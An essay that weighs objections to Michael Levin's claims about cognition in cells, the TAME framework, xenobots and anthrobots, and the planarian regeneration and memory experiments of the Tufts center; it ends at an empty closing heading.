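# The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts: objections to its claims about cognition and living robots

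## What the center claims and how it defines cognition

The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University is a biology research center in Medford, Massachusetts. Its scientists study how cells build, maintain and repair a body. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, directs it. Microsoft co-founder Paul G. Allen provided the founding money for this center and a similar one at Stanford, according to Tufts Now's *Tufts Receives $10 Million to Study Life Sciences* (2016). The Allen Institute's *The Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group announces Allen Discovery Center at Tufts* gives the terms as $10 million over four years and possibly $20 million over eight. An eight-year term would have ended in 2024, and it is unclear who pays for the center now. It is still running, and its staff page, *Our Team*, lists Levin as principal investigator, with a deputy director and several staff scientists.

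Much of the center's work concerns bioelectricity, the voltage differences and ion flows across cell membranes that occur in all cells and help guide growth. The Tufts biologists also work with roboticists at the University of Vermont, including Joshua Bongard. Roughly, the Vermont team searches for body designs by computer and the Tufts team builds them from frog cells. Together they produced xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells. In *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, Brown (2021) later announced for the University of Vermont that xenobots could also replicate themselves, a joint result of the two universities and Harvard's Wyss Institute.

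Objections to the center start with its vocabulary. Levin speaks of memory, goals, decisions and minds in cells and tissues, and lately in simple algorithms too. His fullest defense of this language is *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022), a long theoretical paper that gives his framework its acronym, TAME.

### The commitments behind TAME

Levin denies that any sharp line separates real cognition from "just physics". His first argument is evolutionary. If humans have true preferences and some distant ancestor had none, then at some point a parent without them must have had a child with them, and nobody believes that. His second argument comes from engineering. Builders could make a machine that is 5 percent human brain cells and 95 percent robotics, one with the proportions reversed, or any mixture in between, and no percentage looks like the point at which cognition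 begins.

Both arguments work well against a sharp line between systems that have cognition and systems that don't. They give less support to the claim that even the simplest systems have some cognition, because a property can fade gradually and still reach zero. Levin seems to recognize this, since he calls it an open question whether the scale has a true zero or only ever smaller amounts.

TAME's next commitment is that minds are not limited to one kind of material. Ion channels and neurotransmitters are older than neurons, and organisms without neurons do things that textbooks attribute to brains. *Uncovering cognitive similarities and differences, conservation and innovation* (Levin, Keijzer and colleagues, 2021) lists memory, learning, decision making and anticipation among the capacities that biologists have observed in such organisms. The study of these capacities is called basal cognition.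 Levin extends the point to how minds originate, arguing that if evolution could produce them by blind trial and error, deliberate engineering should be able to as well. This argument is about what is possible, and it leaves open whether any existing machine has a mind.

The framework is practical in that it uses experiment, not philosophy, to decide how much agency a system has. The investigator tries several models of the system and keeps the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives two examples. Thermodynamics explains everything a thermos does, so nobody needs to suppose that it knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold. But Newton's laws can't predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go next, and a model of the mouse's goals does much better. The thermos is the more important example because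 it shows that the rule can count against attributing agency to a system.

Levin also concedes that a biologist can pursue his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting the "minds everywhere" claim. The experiments could therefore succeed even if his argument about minds fails, and their success alone would not prove that argument.

### The axis of persuadability

Levin arranges systems along what he calls the axis of persuadability. A system's place on it depends on what someone has to do to change its behavior.

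A mechanical clock is at the low end of the axis. No one can argue with it or reward it, so anyone who wants it to run differently has to understand its works and alter them. A thermostat is further along, because its owner can adjust it by turning a dial without knowing how it works. A trained animal is further still. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. No one today could wire that skill into the bird neuron by neuron, but a trainer can teach it with food because the pigeon's own brain does the rewiring. A person is at the far end, and a few sentences of good argument may lead them to change their whole plan of life. Systems further along the axis can be changed with less intervention and less knowledge of their internal workings.

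An investigator who overestimates a system's agency ends up, in Levin's words, "attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats", while one who underestimates it is stuck managing details that the system would have handled alone. Biologists have traditionally treated overestimation as the serious mistake, following a rule called Morgan's Canon, which tells them to avoid mental explanations wherever a simpler one will do. In *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin call overestimating agency no worse than underestimating it. That seems right for an engineer choosing a tool, since a bad choice shows up in testing and does about the same harm either way. It is less obviously right for the public, who are given a belief about frog cells and have no way to test it.

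The axis is also less useful for measurement than it sounds. Levin defines a system's place on it as the ratio of prediction and control gained to effort and knowledge put in, but the 2022 paper gives no units for either side, and he grants that the waypoints still need more rigorous work. A later proposal, search efficiency, is an attempt to quantify part of the axis.

### Goal, memory, cognition

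Levin defines his mental terms operationally, by specifying what to do or measure to tell whether a word applies. His argument depends most on the definition of a goal, which comes from cybernetics, the study, begun in the 1940s, of feedback and control in machines and animals. A goal in this sense is a state that a system works to reach or restore, by different routes, after something disturbs it. Such a system needs one part to measure the present state, one to store the target (which engineers call the setpoint), and one to reduce the difference between them.

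A thermostat has a goal in this sense. If someone sets it to 20 degrees and then opens a window, the room might cool to 17. The sensor registers the temperature, the device compares it with the stored 20, and the heater runs until the room is back at 20. If the room starts at 10 degrees, it still reaches 20, but the heater runs longer. The word "goal" is useful here because someone who knows the setpoint can predict tomorrow's temperature, and can change it by changing the setpoint, without rewiring the device.

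A thermostat can have a goal in Levin's sense without feeling cold or knowing that it has a goal. Levin would call that knowledge a purpose, and he keeps it separate. The thermostat also has only one means to its end. If the heater breaks, the switch stays on while the room freezes. It therefore reaches its goal "by different routes" only in the thin sense that the heater runs for longer or shorter periods. When somebody objects that thermostats have no goals or preferences, Levin replies that whatever full-blown goals are, they must have had primitive versions, and that a simple feedback circuit makes a good "hydrogen atom" for them. This reply combines a harmless definition of a goal with the hypothesis that human aims are built up from many such loops, somewhat as matter is built up from atoms. The hypothesis may be correct, but observing a thermostat cannot show that it is.

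The Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* also gives a looser definition, under which a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools give an engineer "good traction on the system". By that standard even a bowling ball has a tiny goal. The builder of a roller coaster has to get the car up the hill but can rely on it to roll down by itself, and the same is true of the ball. The ball fails the three-part test that the thermostat passed, because it has no sensor and no stored target. The stricter definition is more useful for settling disputes because more things can fail it.

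In the 2022 paper, Levin defines memory as a "change of future behavior caused by past events". Even a road map meets this definition, because it folds again along its old crease. Levin requires more of a Self, his word for a system that owns goals and memories as a whole. A Self must have compound memories, such as a learned link between two events, that none of its parts has alone. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell does both, so the association belongs to the rat as a whole.

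Cognition covers the processing between perception and action that lets a system draw on the past, anticipate what comes next and generalize from one case to others. The thermostat does badly by this definition because it stores a setpoint but keeps no history, so it responds to the hundredth open window exactly as it did to the first. Intelligence is how well a system reaches its goals despite obstacles, including whether it can move away from a target for a while in order to get there. A dog may run away from its food to get round a fence, whereas a ball that rolls into a dip can't climb out to reach lower ground.

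### Dennett's stance and Levin's test

Levin says he took the core of this from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher and for years his colleague at Tufts. Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. People do this when they predict a chess program's move by asking which move would win, without considering its circuits. According to Philosophy Now's *I’ve Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett*, the stance is justified by its overall success in predicting what others do.

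Levin adds control to prediction, so that the stance becomes a choice among tools: rewire, reset, train or persuade. He also wants biologists to drop the scare quotes. He thinks a cell that knows and a cell that "knows" differ only in how useful a model that includes knowledge will be. This is consistent with his rejection of sharp lines, but it makes a writer's meaning less clear, because the quotation marks used to show which end of the scale the writer had in mind.

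In *Cognition all the way down*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Levin and Dennett (2020) complain that biologists readily say an antibody seeks its target but, if pressed, call this a figure of speech. They think this caution has become too restrictive, much as behaviorism once kept psychologists from talking about hopes and plans. They point out that engineers have had a respectable science of goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s.

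Levin and Dennett also limit their claims. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) quotes their comparison of cells to "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents. The blog post *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that their essay does not attribute consciousness to simple systems. Mind Matters (2020) reproduces a passage in which they call all of us "physical mechanisms made of physical mechanisms". The 2020 position is modest, much more so than some of what Levin has said since.

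Levin argues that a framework for describing cognition should be judged by whether it leads to discoveries and better control. The Levin Lab says, "Cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims." On this view, to call a tissue intelligent is to recommend a set of methods for dealing with it. One of his examples is the gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. Most biologists would try to change the network's behavior by altering the genes, but someone who suspects that it can learn would try training it with a series of stimuli. Researchers have found several kinds of learning in computer models of such networks.

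Some of Levin's critics reply that they could run the same experiments without the philosophy. Levin answers that for thirty years they didn't, because their own frameworks never suggested them. This is hard to check, since nobody can rerun those decades with a different vocabulary. A framework can also lead to discoveries without being true, as when Kepler found his third law of planetary motion while looking for musical harmonies in the heavens. Levin responds in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that scientists only ever have metaphors, some better than others, and that cognitive terms do not state what a system is. But in the same essay he recommends attention to "the minds of cells", which sounds like a claim that cells have minds.

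### What a claim of cognition can mean

The description "this tissue remembers its injury" might be useful, meaning that experimenters do better if they plan as though the tissue had kept a record. If a simpler model predicted just as well, that reason for using the description would be gone, as happened with the thermos.

Or it might report a measured capacity, meaning that the injury changed what the tissue later did by a stated amount and that controls ruled out more ordinary causes, such as leftover damage. A failed replication would count against that. Levin speaks in this sense when he tells Craig, in the interview *Michael Levin*, that his group has found memory and learning capacity in cells and tissues. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) take the same direction in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, where they look for the mark of the cognitive in measurable efficiency. Levin also insists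 that estimates of cognition depend on the observer, which is compatible with the measured reading only if the observers first agree on the test.

The sentence might also mean that the tissue has inner experience and feels something when it is injured. Levin mostly sets this reading aside and says he is sticking to observable questions, but in the 2022 paper he infers that systems which steer growth or gene activity "should also have some (if very minimal) degree of consciousness". He also doubts that outside observation could ever settle the matter. Results about setpoints or training are not direct evidence for or against this reading, and the operational definitions do not require inner experience.

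Readers still tend to infer a claim about experience. McCormick, who spent time with Levin, describes in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* a quest to understand the minds that Levin believes inhabit our cells and our computers' algorithms. Few people would take "minds" there to mean a recommended set of engineering methods.

Critics object that Levin uses ordinary words so broadly that they mean very little, and that he and his partners exaggerate when they promote clumps of frog cells as robots. They also object that his view leads to panpsychism, the doctrine that mind or experience is a basic and widespread feature of the world.

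## Whether xenobots are robots

The first xenobots have the best claim to be called robots, because a computer designed them and researchers then checked whether they moved as designed. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used an evolutionary algorithm. Each design was a clump of simulated cubes, some passive like skin and some contracting like heart muscle. The algorithm measured how far each clump traveled in ten simulated seconds, deleted the slow ones and replaced them with altered copies of the fast ones. The team ran this process 100 times from different random starts.

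The early winning designs bounded with no part touching the ground for nearly half of each stride, which the real clumps of frog tissue could not do. So the researchers added water to the simulation and randomized the timing of the contractions. A design could then do well only if its shape turned uncoordinated twitching into steady travel. The researchers also threw out designs that were more than half muscle or had gaps so narrow that living tissue would close them.

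Douglas Blackiston, the Tufts biologist who has made all the team's xenobots, built the chosen design by hand. He mainly used animal caps, pieces of tissue from early frog embryos. A cap cut out and left in a mild salt solution rounds up into a ball of skin and grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that can push it through water. Blackiston put tissue that would become heart muscle between two caps, let the layers heal together for an hour, and carved the result with forceps and a hot wire. He had injected the embryos that supplied the caps with RNA to suppress cilia, so only muscle could move the finished clump.

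The team built six copies of one xenobot design and tracked them over 27 ten-minute runs. They traveled in the predicted direction, and chance is an unlikely explanation (P < 0.01). Turning the same six upside down reduced the distance they covered, as it had in the simulation. Shape and muscle placement therefore affected movement, which a claim of design requires. The result is narrow, however, because it covers one design and one behavior. Loose particles also collected into piles as real xenobots moved among them, but xenobots carried objects in a pouch only in simulation.

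### Cilia and a protein that changes color

The next xenobots, described by Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, were simpler. They had no heart muscle and moved using cilia. According to Claire L. Evans in *But then people argue, what's life?*, the researchers also let the cells form spheres by themselves instead of carving them to a computer's design.

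The announcement that SciTechDaily reprinted describes life forms that "self-assemble a body from single cells" and have "recordable memory". The first phrase is misleading because xenobots are usually made from a whole animal cap, which heals into a ball in about an hour. Loose cap cells will also form a ball if someone brings them back together, but it isn't necessary to separate them first.

The memory is a protein that changes color under light of a particular wavelength. A researcher can later tell from the color whether the xenobot has been exposed to that light. This can fairly be called memory in the sense that photographic film has memory. It does not meet Levin's own definition, which requires a past event to change future behavior, because only the researcher reads the record. Sam Kriegman, the team's roboticist, later listed memory among the things that genetic modification might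 one day give xenobots.

### One to four generations

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put 12 of the ciliated balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells from frog embryos and left them overnight. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. The cells stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop over five days into a new ball that swam by itself. When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without swimmers, no new balls formed at any density they tried, which showed that the swimming had made the piles.

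Between rounds, people separated the offspring from the parents, washed away leftover cells, raised the young balls for five or six days, picked the 12 largest and supplied a fresh dish of loose cells. Even with this help, four of the five trials produced only one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller until they were too small to swim.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better parent shape, and it found a C. In three trials, C-shaped parents gave two, three and four generations, and the first of these trials ended early because of a fungal infection. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3, which Kriegman and colleagues call an increase of 250 percent, but it is 150 percent. The difference is statistically significant, though it rests on eight trials at various cell densities. The C-shaped parents had round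 offspring, because Blackiston had carved the C and the offspring did not inherit it. This complicates calling the offspring copies.

Press accounts give different numbers of generations. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* gives three for the basic xenobots and five for the C-shaped ones, probably because it counts the parents as the first generation.

The same article reports criticism from John Timmer, science editor of Ars Technica, who found the research interesting but denied that xenobots replicate, since they don't make true copies. He thought the team had only found a better way to make moving clumps of cells gather loose cells into smaller clumps. That describes the experiment accurately. Joshua Bongard told Science Friday that the team chose "replication" over "reproduction" because it covers anything that makes copies of itself, and he compared the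 xenobots to bulldozers. Asked whether the offspring resemble the parents, he said that they look "a little bit like them". A ball that makes a smaller swimming ball has arguably replicated once. The word fits the C-shaped parents less well, and using it for either kind requires adding that people kept the process going and that it soon stopped anyway.

### The press releases and the papers

The headline and opening paragraphs of the university announcement suggested that xenobots could keep replicating. Brown wrote that the new xenobots "look and move just like themselves" and go on to build further copies "Again and again." Further down, the release includes Kriegman's explanation that the system normally dies out after one round and is very hard to keep going.

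Levin makes stronger claims in the release than Kriegman does. He says that the cells "use their collective intelligence", and he told CNN, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine repeats, that they "figure out" a new way to reproduce. The experiment compared dishes with and without swimmers, and one shape of swimmer with another, but it did not test intelligence.

The team exaggerated too, as journalists and press officers had. In the abstract of the replication paper, they write that AI can design clusters which "perform useful work as a side effect of replication". The useful work took place in a computer model, where simulated xenobots bumped into simulated wires, batteries and lamps, and some of the lamps came on. Only the body of the paper makes clear that this was a simulation.

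The University of Vermont likewise described a search for xenobots "most able to work together in swarms". The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler (2021), in *Xenobots*, is very skeptical of such language. He points out that xenobots have no nervous system, and that clumping, whether of the xenobots or of things in their dish, doesn't mean they are working together. He seems to be right, at least if working together means adjusting to what the others do, since a dozen bulldozers driving at random would also leave piles.

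Knoepfler also doubts that xenobots heal themselves. He watched a video of a cut xenobot and thought the halves were just sticking back together. The cuts do close, as Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2020, so the disagreement is about how much the word "healing" implies. Frog embryo tissue closes after cutting anyway, and Blackiston relies on this whenever he joins layers.

Knoepfler responds to the newspaper description of xenobots as "entirely new life-forms" by comparing them to a skin biopsy or a plucked hair, whose cells stay alive for a while. He underestimates how long xenobots last, saying "some hours" when the ciliated ones swim for 10 to 14 days. But surviving for two weeks on stored yolk doesn't make them organisms, and Blackiston agrees with Knoepfler that they aren't.

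### Animal caps under another name

Developmental biologists have a more basic complaint, which is that the preparation is not new. Biologists have cut animal caps out of frog embryos for decades and know that the resulting balls can move. According to Pioneer Works, the most common objection to the project on social media was that the team had rebranded this familiar preparation for hype.

The team replied in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022), an essay in a robotics journal. Its four authors disagreed, so each wrote a separate commentary. Their table of terms has four different entries for "xenobot".

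Blackiston concedes most of the biologists' point. The simplest designs "are indeed spherical animal caps", he writes, and he would not claim to have discovered anything new or unexpected in the way they move. He compares them to windup toys. He avoids the word "xenobot" as nontechnical, prefers "biomachine", and thinks biologists should keep calling an unmodified cap a cap. But he defends using known tissues as building materials, with muscle or cilia placed where a designer wants them. He says rational design, autonomy and the ability to do work that people specify make something a robot, regardless of its material. Other researchers have made robots from pine cones, oat seeds and liquid droplets.

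Blackiston, who had built every xenobot, is also the most critical of the four about publicity. Several periodicals had stated or implied that xenobots have some degree of cognition, or that the cells come up with new functions by themselves. He writes that "the data do not support these speculations", and he had taken his name off several articles. He adds that scientists who deal closely with the press both make the product and sell it, and admits that his own communication had sometimes fallen short.

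Kriegman grants that a moving piece of an animal is not a robot, but argues that it becomes one when people combine and shape tissues to get a behavior they want. He finds no sign, though, that a whole xenobot uses its senses to guide its movement. Engineers call this open-loop control, meaning that nothing the system senses corrects its action. Xenobots sometimes seem to "decide" to turn around or to take an interest in an object, and Kriegman reports that bundles of blind motors do the same when something tips them into a new position. He thinks sticky particles could explain the healing as well, which is close to what Knoepfler saw in the video. He writes that xenobots currently "cannot solve any problems at all" and warns that biological robots may never become a viable technology, a point he says can get lost in the rhetoric around xenobots.

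These are strong concessions from the first author on both the design paper and the replication paper, and they make his earlier answer to the biologists harder to maintain. In 2021 he had told Evans that a xenobot is a robot because it does useful work, "or something that is the rudiments of useful work", and after 2022 only the second part of that claim remains.

Bongard rejects the question. He thinks that people impose the lines between robot and organism, body and brain, or machine and instructions, and that xenobots help to break them down. For example, a self-replicating xenobot has no stored instruction to find loose cells and push them together. Its shape determines how it moves, and its movement gathers the cells into piles. This is a good point about replication, which many people had imagined as a machine reading a blueprint, but it doesn't settle whether the word "robot" fits.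 If the boundary between robots and organisms is a fiction, the claim to have made the first living robots also means less.

Levin answers that xenobots are both engineered and natural. Engineers can add parts, but they can also get new forms by releasing cells from their normal constraints. He argues that skin cells in a tadpole form a flat barrier because neighboring cells induce them to, and that once free of those neighbors they make a moving "proto-organism" instead. On this view, the engineer guides cells that already have their own abilities and does not need to specify every step.

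Removing things can be engineering when the person chooses the result, as a gardener does when clipping a hedge into the shape of a peacock. Someone who cuts out an animal cap gets a swimming ball whether or not they wanted one, so Levin's argument works better for the carved xenobots than for the plain ones. It also fits the first xenobots badly. He writes that in xenobots "nothing was added", and he defines a xenobot as something that frog skin cells form by default. The 2020 design contained heart tissue and RNA to suppress its cilia, so his definition excludes the design that made the name famous.

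Levin says in the essay that the team had not yet made any claims about how much agency xenobots have, because that work was still under way. His framework requires this caution, since it leaves such questions to experiment. But the statement is hard to reconcile with telling the public a year earlier about the cells' collective intelligence. He also invites readers to register predictions of what such cells will do, which would be a useful check on both sides.

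Levin and Bongard disclose in the essay that they co-founded Fauna, a company that works on AI-designed biological robots. This connection is a reason to give extra weight to the team's concessions, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Trying the definition out

Being made of flesh doesn't by itself disqualify a xenobot from being a robot. Ball (2020), in *Living robots*, points out that the original robots, in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, were made of a flesh-like dough. But the word "robot" comes from the Czech for "labourer", and Bongard keeps that idea in his definition, quoted in Popular Science, of a robot as something that acts "on its own on behalf of people".

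A plain animal cap swims without help, so it has autonomy of a sort, but nobody designed its shape or movement, and it has no assigned task. By Blackiston's three requirements it is not a robot, and he would agree. But the round parents in the replication experiment were plain caps, or very nearly. The team called them "wild-type reconfigurable organisms", and biologists use "wild-type" to mean unaltered. Five of the eight trials behind the news of self-replicating robots used these parents.

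Blackiston can avoid this problem because he also allows the word "biomachine" when someone uses a thing's movement for a task. The same ball would then change from a cap into a machine when an experimenter gave it cells to pile up. Knoepfler made a similar point in a later post, *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids*. Organoids are lab-grown clusters of cells that imitate an organ, and he suspects that the main difference between them and biobots is what the scientist intends to do with them. Intentions are a reasonable basis for a label, but they don't show what the cells can do.

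The muscle-driven design of 2020 has a better claim to be called a robot than the plain spheres. An algorithm chose its layout, the test with the upside-down copies showed that the layout mattered, and the design ran for days without help. But it only crawled in the expected direction. A windup toy that crosses the floor would qualify by the same standard, and Blackiston's own comparison suggests he would accept this. He also writes that the designs will move from "biomachine" toward "biobot proper" only as they come to sense and respond to their surroundings. "Robot" is therefore defensible for the carved designs in a weak sense that includes windup toys, but it is a poor description of the plain spheres.

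### Anthrobots and later work

Since then the Tufts group has made similar clusters from human cells. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) describes "Anthrobots", each of which grows from a single cell of an adult human airway. It grows in a gel for two weeks and then in a thinner liquid, where it can swim using its cilia. Anthrobots can cross a sheet of human nerve cells in a dish, and scratches in the sheet close quickly where Anthrobots are present.

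Knoepfler thinks this could be useful but asks whether the fluid the clusters grew in would have the same effect by itself. That would be easy to test, and if it did, the explanation would be secreted chemicals rather than tiny robots making repairs. He also found few laboratories working on xenobots, and much of the xenobots' movement looks random to him.

Some newer research strengthens the case for design. *AggreBots* (2025) describes a way to configure cilia-driven clusters by joining tissue modules, so that the arrangement of the modules helps determine how the cluster moves. Blackiston had named this kind of control as a future goal, and a plain animal cap doesn't offer it.

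*The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) still lists sensing inside the body among the things that biobots promise. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells* (2025) reports which genes frog cells use once they are removed from the embryo, without added genes or chemicals. Such data can show that cells make the parts for detecting something, but not that a xenobot steers by what it detects.

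A new "control modality" doesn't overturn Kriegman's conclusion if it means that an experimenter has found another way to influence the cells. A windup toy also changes course when someone shakes the table. To overturn the conclusion, a xenobot would have to correct its path using what it senses, and do so more reliably than a bundle of motors with the same shape but no sensors. A claim of learning would also require a response that changes with experience, lasts after the stimulus has gone, and doesn't come from fatigue or damage.

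## Whether cells have memory and goals

The center's best evidence for a change that outlasts its stimulus comes from planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts the head and tail off a planarian, the middle piece normally grows a head at the front wound and a tail at the back. The cells at both wounds have the same genes, so genes alone can't explain why one end grows a head and the other a tail.

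### Worms with two heads

Levin thinks voltage accounts for much of the difference. Neighboring cells exchange ions through channels called gap junctions, and a chemical that blocks these channels disturbs the electrical pattern along the fragment. In the species *Dugesia japonica*, a brief block can produce a worm with a head at each end. In *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, Oviedo and colleagues report cutting such worms again in plain water, long after the blocker had left their tissues. The pieces regrew two heads, and so did later generations.

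Neither leftover chemical nor mutation seems to explain why the worms kept growing two heads. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol, a common gap junction blocker, becomes undetectable after a few hours of washing and does not alter the worm's genetic sequences. The change is also reversible. According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), it persisted until Levin bathed pieces of the worms in a different chemical.

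Durant and colleagues altered the voltage pattern in worms with an ionophore, a chemical that carries ions across cell membranes. The treated worms had one head, and the genes typical of heads were active only at that end, but when the researchers cut them, they grew two heads. This result rules out the explanation that a worm regrows two heads because it already had two. Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the voltage pattern does not simply reflect the worm's current body. They call it a memory of the body the worm will build if injured.

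### Worms that lost their heads after training

Levin has also looked for memory in the everyday sense. Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, used a machine to train worms and score their behavior. The machine took five years to develop, according to the lab's account on the Node, a community site for developmental biologists. Some worms lived in dishes with rough, laser-etched floors and others in smooth dishes. The researchers then cut off the heads, waited two weeks for the tails to grow new ones, and put the worms in rough dishes with liver in the middle.

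Scientific American reported that worms already familiar with rough dishes before they were decapitated "learned to go for the food more quickly". Psychologists call such faster relearning "savings". It is weaker evidence of memory than a worm heading straight for the liver would be, and the lab itself saw "plenty of room" for a training method that leaves a more robust memory. No one knows where the memory survived. Tufts Now's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013) reports the researchers' suggestion that traces outside the brain imprint themselves on the new brain through an unidentified mechanism.

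Research on flatworm memory has a bad history. In the 1950s the psychologist James McConnell began training planarians to contract in response to light by pairing it with an electric shock, and he later reported that worms could acquire memories by eating trained worms. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated the original training. They gave 12 worms 125 pairings of light and shock over two days, and gave 12 others the same stimuli unpaired. In the older experiment they were copying, worms gained about 1.4 responses per block of 25 trials, but their own worms showed no gain. They also tried a recent protocol, other stimuli and a second species, without success.

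Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about what a worm has done. In the light-and-shock experiment, when at least one of two scorers saw a contraction, both saw it only 22 percent of the time. The Tufts machine avoids this problem. Kelso and colleagues also did not test the rough-floor task, and they say their failure doesn't rule out planarians learning in other situations.

*Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* (Samuel, Hakes and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable evidence. Untrained worms preferred a rough surface to a smooth one. After 12 days of sugar on the smooth surface, 15 worms spent an average of 1,193 seconds of an 1,800-second test there. The researchers then cut these worms in two and put the 30 pieces on the rough surface. Within half an hour, 27 had moved to the smooth one. Of 20 pieces from untrained worms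 that started on the smooth surface, 16 ended up on the rough one. However, two pieces of one worm are not independent data, and the test after regrowth used only six sugar-trained worms.

Even a solid replication would not show which cells had kept the memory. A planarian's nerve cords run the length of its body, so a tail without a brain still has many neurons. The trained worms therefore provide less evidence than the two-headed ones about whether non-neural tissue remembers anything.

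### Persistence or memory

Some critics say that a tissue with two stable states shows only persistence, like a light switch that stays where somebody leaves it. On this account, the worm's electrical network can settle into a one-headed or a two-headed state, the blocker switches it from one to the other, and a second chemical can switch it back.

Levin's definition of memory is so broad that a creased road map and a light switch both meet it, so we learn little from the fact that a worm does too. The experiments show about one bit of storage, since Chis-Ciure and Levin claim only that a worm's body can hold at least one of two patterns. That bit matters a great deal to the worm, but it doesn't contain the instructions for building an eye.

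Other critics say that cells following simple local rules can produce an elaborate body without any goal, through complexity or emergence alone. The Levin Lab agrees that open-loop emergence, in which the rules just run forward, can be described without cognitive language, but replies that growing tissue also takes new actions to reach the same result after a disturbance.

McCormick describes a 2012 study in which Levin and two collaborators disrupted the bioelectric signals of frog embryos so that facial parts formed in the wrong shapes and places. They then measured 32 points on each tadpole's face over several months. The misplaced parts moved by unusual routes and different distances until they came close to a normal arrangement. If the parts had followed a fixed list of movements, the faces would have stayed just as scrambled.

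In the stricter sense, a goal requires a stored target, so returning to a state after a disturbance is not enough. A dented soap bubble becomes round again because of surface tension, without any stored target. The flatworm experiments support Levin's view because they change what the tissue rebuilds without changing its genes, whereas nobody can give a soap bubble a new shape to return to. The case for goals in growing tissue is therefore fairly strong, provided that "goal" means a stored target like a thermostat's setting.

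### The mark of the cognitive

The philosopher Fred Adams sets a standard for cognition that a thermostat would not meet. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, he argues that people who say cells learn and decide have stretched those words without finding the processes. He thinks cognition requires states that carry meaning. Such a state must be about something and must present that thing in a particular way, as when someone believes that Clark Kent is in the room but not that Superman is. The state must also be capable of being false.

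Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that growing tissue has all of this in basic form. They say the voltage pattern in a normal-looking worm is about a body that doesn't exist yet. The pattern is arbitrary because it doesn't resemble a head or contain the forces that build one. It works only because the cells respond to it in a certain way, and growth can go wrong when they misread it.

The reply does best on the first requirement, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room also holds a value for a state that doesn't exist yet. The reply is less convincing on error. If a worm with an altered pattern grows two heads, the pattern may have been false, or it may have been a correct instruction for an unusual worm. Deciding which requires a standard for what the pattern ought to be, and the voltage readings don't provide one. Nothing in the flatworm results corresponds to the Clark Kent case. Adams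 can therefore accept all the experimental results and still deny that the tissue thinks.

Some people say that applying mental words to cells is a category error, like asking what color a number is. Levin's more general reply, in *against mind blindness*, is that whether something is a category error is an empirical question. The Levin Lab points out that applying the same laws to falling objects on Earth and to the planets would once have seemed a category error.

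He is right that categories can change, and that nobody should rule out learning in cells without looking. But Newton's laws were accepted because the same equations gave the right numbers on Earth and in the heavens. Extending "memory" from brains to skin would need something similar, such as a law of learning that holds for both. An experiment alone can't decide whether a critic and a biologist mean the same thing by a word. The lab also says skeptics must state the conditions that cognition has to meet, and Adams has stated his.

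A better test of shared laws is whether cells can learn by association. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a review by Loy and colleagues, who found that the evidence for this in single-celled organisms is clearly limited and that at least some attempts to replicate it have failed. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult but remain optimistic. They also suggest that the definitions of phenomena such as Pavlovian conditioning may need to expand for unfamiliar kinds of organism. They may be right, but if the definition is expanded after cells have failed the old test, passing the new one is much weaker evidence of shared laws.

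### How much bioelectricity explains

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, who also argues that organisms are fundamentally different from algorithms, thinks Levin exaggerates the role of bioelectricity. This dispute is empirical, and the flatworm experiments provide evidence for both sides.

Researchers can also make two-headed planarians by silencing the gene for β-catenin, a protein that helps determine which end becomes the head, or by using drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine signaling. So changing voltage is one of several ways to produce a second head. The Levin Lab says that long-term storage also involves the cell's internal skeleton and which genes are active, so "bioelectric memory" is a slightly misleading name for whatever keeps the worm two-headed. The lab also says that some electrical signals are simple triggers that carry almost no detail about what to build.

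In Levin's favor, the lab reports getting the same effect through many different channels and ions as long as the voltage is right, which is what we would expect if voltage were the cause and the particular channel mattered little. In *bioelectrical signaling has rich history*, a letter to Physics Today, Levin also points to experiments in which changing the voltage made tissue form a complete eye in the wrong place. Voltage may control growth the way an ignition key starts a car, without containing the plans for the engine. It would then be very useful to medicine, but genes, chemistry and mechanics would still explain most of growth. Jaeger's complaint is fair against stronger claims about voltage.

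### Whether the vocabulary was needed

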